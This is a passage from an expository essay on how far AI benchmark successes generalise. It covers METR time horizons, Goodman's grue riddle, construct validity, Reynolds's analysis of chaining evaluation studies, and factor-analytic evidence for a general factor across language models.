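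A curve in which success depends only on length describes a system that succeeds on short tasks and fails on long ones. Real models fit this only partly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each task had been a coin toss for GPT-5, six attempts would all have succeeded on only one task in 64. So GPT-5 was erratic on some tasks, but on most it either had the ability or didn't, and a user who got a bad answer on one of those would have gained nothing by asking again.

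Length is also a rough guide to difficulty. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, found that tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for models. "80% success at this length" can therefore mean an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length, or on a task picked at random from all those of that length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, the reanalysis put the 80% horizon at 21 minutes in the first sense and under one minute in the second. METR's own figure was about 15 minutes.

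METR staff disputed part of this in the comments. They thought their curve was closer to the random-task sense because it already includes every task of a given length, hard and easy, and the reanalysis's author withdrew the statement that METR measures the average-task sense. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the reanalysis was treating errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people as differences in difficulty. So the size of the effect is unclear, but an unfamiliar two-hour task given to a model may be far harder than the average two-hour task.

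Models also sometimes fail tasks that should be very easy, which can distort the horizon. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, even though this hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, so it reached the 50% line later. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

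METR has also had to decide what counts as one task. It requires a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. In early 2026 its suite had about 230 tasks, grouped into about 80 families of one to twenty similar tasks. METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of twenty therefore has about four and a half times the weight of a family of one, rather than the twenty times it would have if every task counted equally. If the cookery examiner used these weights, splitting the tart into ten would raise the cook's score from 50% to 59%, rather than to 74%. This reduces the problem, but somebody still has to decide which tasks are similar enough to be a family.

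The choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes (METR 2026). The models were the same, though a small part of the change came from new testing software and some was noise. Similarly, in the March post, leaving out the tasks that METR had made public, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of five machine-learning research tasks on which the model did unusually well.

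METR is open about how rough the figures are. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide partly because Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few failures from which to estimate its limit.

Another objection is that half is too low a standard. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that a graph requiring only 50% success doesn't address unreliability at all, which has been the main problem with these systems. A higher standard makes the horizon much shorter. Marcus gives a horizon of up to sixteen hours at 50% at the time of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives that model four hours at 80%.

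METR can't currently measure a 99% horizon. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, which is also the number that the 3/n bound gives for a failure rate of 1%. METR adds that without enough diversity, testers could miss the type of task that a model fails in use. The tasks would also have to be nearly perfect. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

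### Where the failures are

METR's "half" still leaves open whether the failures are concentrated in particular sub-domains, as the specialist's are. They are clearly concentrated in particular domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for software, contest mathematics and science questions were between 50 and 200 minutes or more, but for operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking they were 40 to 100 times shorter. On one of those computer-use benchmarks, 75% of the failures examined were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks, so one weakness caused failures across many otherwise different tasks. The January 2026 note adds that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

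Success can also vary widely within one field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But success was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds figures of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some of this variation could be due to length, if watching a training run is usually a shorter job than writing serving code. Still, the agents look like a less extreme version of the specialist. None of their sub-domains is at 0% or 100%, but a manager who knew only the 46% would expect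 too little of them in monitoring training runs and too much in writing serving code.

Models seem to be weaker still at work that depends on judgment. In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that reported continued exponential progress. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks are relevant to whether AI can take over AI research, and a longer horizon on programming tasks would not have revealed either result.

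Naam thinks that the half of a domain that benchmarks cover is a poor guide even to ordinary technical work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their companies, Naam estimates that models reach 80% success only on tasks that take people up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour, and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths expected from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of this gap arises because METR's human times come from people who are new to the code, and an expert who knows the project might need only a tenth as long. That would still leave a three- or fourfold difference, which Naam attributes to selection, because benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and a lot of real work isn't like that.

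## Which description of a success can be extended to untested tasks?

Extending a success to new tasks requires describing it, and the same successes fit many descriptions. Suppose a cook has made a lemon tart, a cheesecake and a trifle, all from written recipes. The restaurant owner could sum this up as "can cook", "can make desserts" or "can follow a recipe". All three fit, but only "can cook" gives a reason to expect a good stew made without a recipe. Ordering more desserts from written recipes won't help the owner choose between them.

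In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that this difficulty affects all reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones.

### Green and grue

Only some observations that fit a general statement are evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) gives two examples. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is some evidence that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no evidence that all the men in the room are. Both inferences have the same grammatical form, so the form can't explain why only the first is any good.

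Goodman's riddle makes the problem harder:

1. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green. This seems to support "all emeralds are green".
2. Pick a future date, say the start of 2030, and define a new word. A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue.
3. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, because someone examined it before 2030 and it was green.
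4. So the same observations fit "all emeralds are grue" equally well.
5. But an emerald that someone first examines in 2031 is grue only if it is blue. The two statements agree about every emerald so far and disagree about that one.

Nobody believes that emeralds are grue, but it is hard to say what is wrong with the idea. Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words a speaker starts with. Let *bleen* mean "examined before 2030 and blue, or not examined before then and green". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green", as "examined before 2030 and grue, or not examined before then and bleen".

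Goodman's answer was *entrenchment*. People have used "green" in many past predictions and have hardly ever used "grue", so when two hypotheses have the same record, the one with the better entrenched words overrides the other. A hypothesis is *projectible*, meaning that people may extend it to new cases, if some cases support it, none contradict it, some remain unexamined, and better entrenched hypotheses override all of its rivals.

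This describes how people choose, but it doesn't explain why their choices should work. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that entrenchment fails as a solution. Other philosophers, including Richard Boyd and Muhammad Ali Khalidi, put more weight on causes and background theory. Emeralds are green because they contain traces of chromium or vanadium, which absorb some colours of light. An emerald still in the ground contains them too, and the date someone examines it makes no difference. This gives a reason to expect unexamined emeralds to be green, but only to someone who already knows a good deal about what causes their colour.

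### The same problem in a benchmark

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies the riddle to AI tests. Suppose a language model does well on a set of legal questions, each printed with the legal texts needed to answer it. An evaluator could say that the model reasons well about law, or that it answers legal questions when someone supplies the text. The two descriptions agree on every question in the test, but only the first suggests that the model would also do well if a lawyer asked for a memo and it had to find the current law, compare sources and cite them. Another thousand questions with the text supplied wouldn't help the evaluator choose between the descriptions, because they agree on those as well.

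Unlike Goodman's "grue", which implies that the 2031 emerald will be blue, "answers questions whose text is supplied" implies nothing about questions without the text. It yields a rival prediction only if someone adds that the model does badly when it has to find the text itself. So the high score is no evidence that the model will fail at legal research. The evaluator hasn't tested legal research yet, which is easy to forget when the skill is called "legal reasoning".

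Entrenchment would favour the broad description, since people have long used "reasons well about law" to make useful predictions. But those predictions were about people, and the phrase may not predict what language models will do. The causal answer would require knowing what inside the model produces its correct responses. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, points out that researchers have mainly found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition, not for anything as broad as reasoning. Reynolds doesn't choose between these answers, and asks only that evaluators state which description they are extending, and to which cases, so that others can look for evidence against it.

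### What a test measures

Psychologists had to deal with rival descriptions long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. They use the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures the quality its makers say it measures.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives an invented example in which scores on test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they show no such tendency.) X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news.

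The two descriptions lead to different predictions outside exams, so we can choose between them by testing those predictions, but not by collecting data on more students and more failed exams. If X measures anxiety, high scorers should also seem tense to their friends and think less clearly when they get electric shocks. If it measures ambition, scores should be related to career aims. In the example, X correlates 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.55 with the effect of the shocks, and hardly at all with career aims, so anxiety is the better description. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of predicted relations around a quality its *nomological network*. They explained that testers need such broad descriptions because a counsellor often has to predict behaviour in a new situation for which nobody has measured any correlation.

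Messick (1994), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, objected to dividing validity into separate types that testers could substitute for one another. Messick wanted a single judgment that covered both what a score means and the social consequences of using it. On this view, a test's validity depends on how people interpret and use its scores. A spelling test might be a good basis for choosing proofreaders but a bad one for choosing surgeons.

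In Michael Kane's procedure, the tester writes out each inference that leads from the raw answers to the final use of the score, along with its assumptions, and then checks them all. A bold claim needs more support than a modest one, and strong evidence for one inference doesn't make up for weak evidence for another.

### Supported steps that don't form a chain

Building on Kane's approach, Reynolds uses *projection* to mean extending an interpretation, prediction or explanation from particular observations to unobserved cases. Whether the evidence is good enough always has to be judged for a particular projection. The same legal score may be good evidence about further questions written under the same rules but poor evidence about a law firm's daily work.

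Real decisions usually depend on several projections in a row. For example, a law firm might reason that a model scores well on a benchmark, so a product built on it should draft good memos, so lawyers should be able to catch the few remaining errors, so the firm can safely use the product. Reynolds argues that even if a sound study supports each step, the studies together may not support the conclusion.

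One possible reason is that the result of one study doesn't match the starting point of the next. Reynolds would compare the end of each step with the start of the next in five respects: the system, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. In an invented example, one study finds that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the text, and another finds that lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in draft memos from a research application. These results don't show that nearly all the reviewed memos are right, because neither study checked for missing precedents. If the application overlooks a decisive precedent in 20% of requests, and nothing in the draft reveals the omission, a fifth of the final memos are seriously defective even though both studies are correct.

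Something similar has happened with real legal-research products. Companies advertised them as free of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) on the grounds that they drew on genuine legal databases. Reynolds cites a 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, which found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated in more than 17% of queries. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

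Studies that match in all five respects can also give the wrong answer when combined. Suppose two systems each draft 100 memos on the same requests. The system with the lower benchmark score produces 45 defective drafts, mostly with invented citations, and the lawyers catch 44 of them. The higher-scoring system produces five, mostly with missing precedents, and the lawyers catch one. Overall, the lawyers catch 45 of the 50 defective drafts, or 90%. Applying that rate to the higher-scoring system predicts 0.5 defective memos per 100 after review, but four actually remain, compared with one for the lower-scoring system.

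In symbols, let B be the benchmark score, D the state of the draft and Z the state of the final memo. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. One study supplies P(D | B), how often systems with a given score produce defective drafts. The other supplies P(Z | D), how often review fixes a defective draft. But the formula requires P(Z | D, B), how often review fixes a defective draft from a system *with that score*. An evaluator can safely substitute one for the other only if the score gives no further information about how well review will work once the state of the draft is known. In the example it gives a lot, because the two systems make different kinds of mistake.

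### The law firm's own test

Reynolds also imagines a firm in Ontario that tests an application on its own cases. The firm wants to use it for two kinds of question in employment law, whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice an employee should get. It takes 200 past requests of each kind. Before anyone sees a draft, lawyers list the authorities that the memo for each request must cite. The application then writes two drafts for each request, one under ordinary conditions and one after the testers add similar but irrelevant cases to its search results.

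The firm decides in advance to accept a defect rate of up to 3% after lawyers have reviewed the memos. It counts a use as supported if it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3% and no final memo contains a citation that leads nowhere. It counts a use as defeated if it can be 95% confident that the rate is above 3%, or if such a citation remains. Anything else is unresolved. Reynolds's invented results are as follows:

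| Question and search results | Defective drafts | Defective after review | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Unresolved |
| Notice period, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Defeated |

Both kinds of question belong to employment law, but success with one gives the firm little evidence about the other. In the unresolved case, the observed defect rate is only 1%, but with 200 memos the true rate could be as high as 3.11%, just over the limit.

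The firm can now use the application for termination clauses, with review, without deciding whether the model "reasons well about law". The firm's results don't show that the benchmark score predicts good memos, because it tested only one application, with one score. To find out, someone would have to run several systems with different scores on the same requests.

A critic could object that Kane already covers this point, since a tester who has to write out every assumption between a score and its use must include the assumption that each study starts from the previous study's conclusion. Reynolds agrees that Kane's theory has room for the point, but Kane's advice about weak links assumes that the links form a chain. AI companies, outside testers and customers carry out separate studies that someone combines afterwards, so evaluators first have to check whether the studies form a chain.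 Reynolds offers a procedure for doing this. The contribution is more practical than theoretical, and nobody has yet tested whether evaluators who follow the procedure make better decisions.

### Three tests with the same average

A study may also report too little for anyone to build on. Suppose testers give a model 100 questions, then give them again with some irrelevant text added, and the average score stays the same. Reynolds describes three things that could have happened:

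- The score on every question stayed the same.
- Fifty questions improved by 0.20 and fifty got worse by 0.20.
- The score on every question stayed the same, but ten questions went badly wrong both times, with an expected loss of 0.80 each.

Let δᵢ be the change in the score on question i, and N the number of questions. The average change, L = (1/N) Σ δᵢ, is zero in all three cases. *Item instability*, INS = (1/N) Σ |δᵢ|, ignores the direction of each change. It is 0.20 when scores improve on half the questions and get worse on the other half, and zero in the other two cases. It therefore detects changes that cancel out in the average, but not the ten bad failures, because those never changed. To find them, a tester has to look at the losses themselves.

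Reynolds cites an experiment in which this kind of movement occurred. It added irrelevant text to benchmark questions, using 32 pairings of a model and a benchmark. The median change in average score was less than one percentage point, while scores on single questions changed by nearly seven. Some of that could be chance, since a model's answers vary between runs and random changes add up in the single-question measure instead of cancelling out. But a law firm that read only the averages couldn't tell whether the model had become worse at the kind of question it cares about.

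### Adding more domains

Reynolds argues that even when a model passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning, descriptions narrower than general ability can explain the results. Perhaps the model succeeds when the questions resemble its training data, or when they are short and self-contained and don't require it to use tools or deal with people. Testing more domains doesn't necessarily rule out these descriptions, because the questions in every domain may share all of these features.

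This limits the earlier calculation, in which success in five of ten sub-domains, chosen at random, raised the chance that a system was general from 50% to 99%. That calculation assumed that a partial system's weaknesses follow the borders between sub-domains. Suppose instead that a partial system succeeds on 95% of short, self-contained questions in every sub-domain and fails at everything else. If the tester sets only such questions, this system passes as often as a general one, and the chance stays at 50% however many sub-domains the tester tries. To tell the two apart, the tester would have to change the suspected feature, for example by setting some long tasks. Reynolds grants that it is stronger evidence if scores in different domains rise and fall together across many models, but doesn't think this shows unlimited generality either.

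An older paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), went further and argued that no dataset can be a general benchmark, because every dataset is finite, specific and tied to a context. It compared "general" benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to show everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Its main examples were ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of language tasks. Researchers treated high scores on these as progress towards general vision or general language understanding. The paper objected that the benchmarks' makers had assembled them from whatever data was easy to get, without a theory of what vision or understanding consists of.

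The way the makers chose the tasks is a better reason for that conclusion than the finite number of tasks. By the 3/n rule, even 300 tasks can put a limit on the failure rate across an enormous domain if the tester draws them at random from all of it. But nobody has a list of everything that counts as understanding language, so nobody can draw from it at random, and a sample of convenient tasks supports conclusions only about tasks like those.

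### How well benchmark makers check their descriptions

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined whether benchmark makers deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts read them and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

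About 78% of the articles defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave any evidence or argument that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Just 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and 17.1% chose at least some of their tasks at random. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Convenient tasks can share hidden features. Problems from the AIME, for example, have numbers that a student can handle without a calculator, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will do with larger ones.

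*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes from this review that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading. The review doesn't quite support that, because it mostly counted what authors reported, and a benchmark can be good even if its makers never explained why. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid for school mathematics, but had more reservations about describing the same scores as "logical reasoning". The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and two experts who read the same article agreed only moderately.

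Freiesleben wants researchers to return to Cronbach and Meehl's approach of testing a network of predictions. Before building a reasoning benchmark, researchers would write down which tasks reasoning consists of, which other abilities should correlate with it and which should be unrelated. They would then build a test for each task, run many models on all of them, and check whether the scores correlate as predicted. Freiesleben suggests starting from a well-supported theory of human abilities, which predicts that reasoning correlates with working memory (holding information in mind while using it) but not with emotional intelligence.

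If a model did very well on reasoning tests and very badly on working memory tests, the prediction would have failed. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since researchers are only beginning to check them properly. But the tests might be sound and the theory might not apply to language models. In that case, "reasoning" wouldn't imply for a model what it implies for a person, and Freiesleben accepts that the network may have to change for this reason. Reynolds adds that even if a network passed every test, that wouldn't show that the results still hold once a developer turns the model into a legal-research tool.

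Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested some predictions of this kind in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. If reasoning and knowledge are different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't. Whether two benchmarks scored answers the same way, such as by multiple choice or grading by another model, predicted the similarity of their rankings about twice as strongly as whether they were meant to measure the same ability.

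The benchmark BBQ is labelled a test of social bias, but that label seemed wrong, because its ranking of models by accuracy was closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or just because it is reasoning badly.

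The overlap between reasoning and knowledge may arise because the benchmarks are too crude to separate two different abilities, in which case a high "reasoning" score is weaker evidence of reasoning than its name suggests. Or the abilities may really go together in these models, so that success in one is evidence of the other. Desai and colleagues didn't adjust for differences in overall ability between models, which could make scores on almost any two benchmarks correlate. Those differences were probably large, since the largest open model had more than a thousand times as many parameters (adjustable connection strengths) as the smallest.

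## Does one success say as much about an AI system as about a person?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on a wide range of others, a pattern psychologists call the *positive manifold*. Someone with a large vocabulary is probably also better than average at arithmetic, at remembering lists and at picturing a shape from behind, though these tasks seem to have little in common. So a school that hears that a pupil has won an olympiad medal can reasonably expect good work in physics too. Whether we can expect something similar of an AI system depends on why the inference works for people.

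### How much one score reveals about a person

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) report that people's scores on two mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. Psychologists summarise such correlations with *factor analysis*, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for them. Ilić and Gignac also report that the largest of these, called the general factor or *g*, usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences in people's scores.

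A correlation of 0.5 makes one score a useful but rough guide to another. A person who scores two standard deviations above average on one test is in about the top 2%. If scores follow a bell curve, the best guess for that person's score on a second test is one standard deviation above average, which is better than about 84% of people. The person has an 88% chance of beating the average on the second test, but only about a 12% chance of reaching the top 2% again.

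Charles Spearman, who described the pattern in 1904, thought that it came from a single general ability. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that many small abilities could produce the same correlations without any general one. Here is a simple version of Thomson's account:

1. There are 100 small abilities. Each person has some of them and lacks others, and having one makes it no more likely that they have another.
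2. Each test draws on 50 of the 100, picked at random, and a person's score is how many of those 50 they have.
3. Two tests will then have about 25 small abilities in common.
4. When two tests each draw on 50 abilities and share 25, their scores correlate at 25/50, or 0.5.

This is roughly the correlation that psychologists find, even though the example contains no general ability. The tests correlate because they overlap. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates *psychometric g*, the statistical pattern, from *psychological g*, a single ability that would cause it. The pattern is well established, but the existence of such an ability is still in dispute.

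Whether Spearman or Thomson was right makes no difference when predicting a person's next test score, but it matters when predicting how they will do on a task unlike any of the tests. If Spearman was right, a high score is evidence about any task that requires general ability, whereas if Thomson was right, it is evidence only about tasks that draw on some of the same small abilities.

### Success that comes from practice

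Practice makes a success weaker evidence of general ability. In 2017 the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled experiments in which children took chess or music lessons. The children's other mental skills and school results seemed to improve a little, but the gains were smaller in better-designed experiments, such as those where the comparison group also took up a new activity. Chess masters and expert musicians tend to score above average on intelligence tests, but this could be because quick learners are more likely to take up chess or music and stay with it.

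Two pupils can solve the same geometry problem and give their teacher different amounts of evidence about their wider ability. The solution is a good sign that a pupil who has never seen a similar problem will also do well in physics, but it mostly shows that the tutoring worked if the pupil has already practised five hundred similar problems with a tutor.

Ilić and Gignac describe a 2011 proposal by the psychologist Douglas Detterman. IBM's Watson had won at Jeopardy, but its builders had designed it for that one game, so Detterman wanted experts on human intelligence to write a new set of IQ tests for computers. In the easier version, programmers could supply data and algorithms after the tests were written. In the harder version, the computer would have to organise the information by itself. Detterman would count only success at the harder version as intelligence.

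Ilić and Gignac think language models may have met the harder standard to some extent, because developers know not to train models on the tests used to evaluate them. But they leave open whether the models show intelligence or only *achievement*, meaning expertise acquired in training. A developer can also avoid the exact test questions but train on thousands of similar ones. How much this training helps with other kinds of task is a separate empirical question.

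### Correlations across AI models

AI models have a positive manifold too, and it is stronger than the human one. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 language models from a public website in March 2024, removed those that looked like near-copies of others, and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests. All the correlations between tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73. If the bell-curve calculation applied to these models, a model in the top 2% on one test would have a 98% chance of beating the average model on another. A mathematics test was the most closely tied to the general factor, which gives some support to judging a model's general standing by its mathematics.

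The correlation is higher than for people partly because models don't get tired and half the tests had 300 questions or more, so luck mattered less. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also more alike than a full set of human ones, since all of them used text and none tested spatial ability. But verbal tests for people correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Another concern is that many public models are modified versions of the same few originals. Reynolds warns that shared data or shared ancestry can make evidence look more independent than it is.

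Other researchers have found much the same on other sets of models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and reasoning problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) factor-analyzed ten widely used benchmarks. The newest analysis, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), used a public leaderboard from July 2026 that includes tests meant to resemble paid work.

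| Analysis | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 72% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | – | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 74.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 0.82 | 90% |

The shares are only roughly comparable. Kearns and Zhu give a share of the variation that the tests have in common, while the others give a share of all the variation. Zhu's 96 also include some models more than once at different settings.

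Researchers agree less about which factors exist besides the general one. One earlier study found three factors among 29 models, and another found eight among 60. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and AI may need a different set.

These figures are for whole tests, and a single success is weaker evidence than a test score. *BenchScope* (2026) looked at individual tasks within two programming benchmarks. It used *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. That sum, the first component, captured 50.5% of the differences on SWE-bench Verified but only 16.5% on BigCodeBench. If K tasks all correlate at r, the first component's share is

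(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

which is close to r when K is large. On that assumption, two BigCodeBench tasks correlate at less than 0.2, although both are programming. Single questions correlate less than whole tests among people too, so anyone judging a pupil or a model by the six problems of an olympiad should be careful.

### Has the general factor become weaker?

Krakauer grouped models by release date and measured how much of the difference in their scores on four benchmarks the first component captured. The share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, when developers mostly made similar models larger. It was 64% for models released after September 2024, by which time there were "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This would suggest that success on one test had become a worse guide to success on another.

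The 64% comes from only four models, though, and Krakauer grants that this is too few to confirm a second factor. A fall from 92% to 77% is better supported. It was measured between the first period and April to September 2024, on five benchmarks and with seven models in each period. Krakauer attributes it to developers beginning to specialise, but higher scores could also explain it. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When models score close together near the top of a test, small chance differences determine their order, and correlations fall even if the models' abilities are as closely related as before.

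Krakauer also subtracted the general component from the scores. The remainders were mostly negatively correlated, at −0.24 on average, which Krakauer reads as a sign that models gain one skill partly at the expense of another. But the subtraction alone produces about this number. The general component was close to a plain average of the five scores, and subtracting an average from five scores leaves remainders that add up to zero. When one remainder is high, the others have to be lower. If they vary equally, their average correlation is −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. The average is therefore no evidence of a trade-off, though differences between the individual correlations may still be informative. For example, competition mathematics and hard science questions stayed positively correlated, at 0.59.

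*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research group Epoch AI, provides better evidence of specialisation. The first component of the scores captures about half the differences between models across a large set of benchmarks. The second is much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks on a computer and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this hadn't made its models exceptional at mathematics.

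### Size, date and effort

Much of the correlation across AI models could arise because larger models, trained on more text with more computing power, usually improve at most things together. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged six to sixteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older pupils have bigger feet and know more words. Among Ilić and Gignac's models, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, and most of the gain came below about ten billion parameters.

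Kearns tried to remove the effect of size. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters, n:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(log n − β)))

Here c is the score from pure guessing, β is how large a model has to be before it does well, and α is how steeply scores rise with size. Kearns then subtracted each predicted score from the real one and correlated the remainders. A positive remainder means that a model did better than others of its size. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the human figure. So size accounts for part of the correlation, but a model that does unusually well for its size on one task still tends to do so on others. Some of the remaining correlation may reflect other kinds of scale, such as the amount of training text, which a parameter count doesn't measure.

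Kearns goes further and concludes that the general factor is an illusion created by size. The evidence is a new statistical model in which size affects several abilities, which in turn affect the scores. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation, while in the new model the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But Kearns had also rescaled the scores, and rescaling them without adding size gave shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the rescaling seems to have split the factor. The new model also predicted scores on left-out tasks with a smaller average error than an older method, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

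Companies rarely publish the size of their best models now, so Zhu used release dates instead. Adjusting for these dates lowered the largest factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few models the true change could be anywhere from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Almost any test will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025, so a wide spread of release dates raises the correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI cautions that this affects figures like the median correlation of 0.73 it found in its database.

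If size or date explains the correlation, one success can still be evidence about other tasks, because it suggests that the model is large or recent. But someone who knows that a model is a company's newest and largest would already expect it to be good at most things, so the success adds less evidence.

Developers' effort could also explain why AI models improve at many tasks together. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes unrelated work to improve, but developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things. Models would improve at everything together in both worlds, so benchmark scores would look much the same.

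The deep world is close to Spearman's account. The contingent world goes further than Thomson's, because scores on two tests can rise together even if the tests don't share small abilities, as long as a developer has enough money to work on both. In that world, success at mathematics is little evidence of how a system will do on a task its developer hasn't worked on. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world. It suggests that a better test would be to benchmark something unusual that no developer has trained for and see whether the scores follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what developers have trained for.

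### Being better at everything is compatible with being bad at most of it

All these correlations compare models with one another. A model that beats other models on one test usually beats them on another, but the correlations don't measure how much of either domain any model can do.

Suppose five cooks from the dessert cook's old cookery school each make a hundred desserts and a hundred roasts. They get 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 of the desserts right and, in the same order, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 of the roasts. The correlation between the two scores is a perfect 1, but the cook who is best at both still ruins 95 roasts. A correlation depends only on how far each cook is above or below the average, so it would stay the same if every cook got 90 more roasts right.

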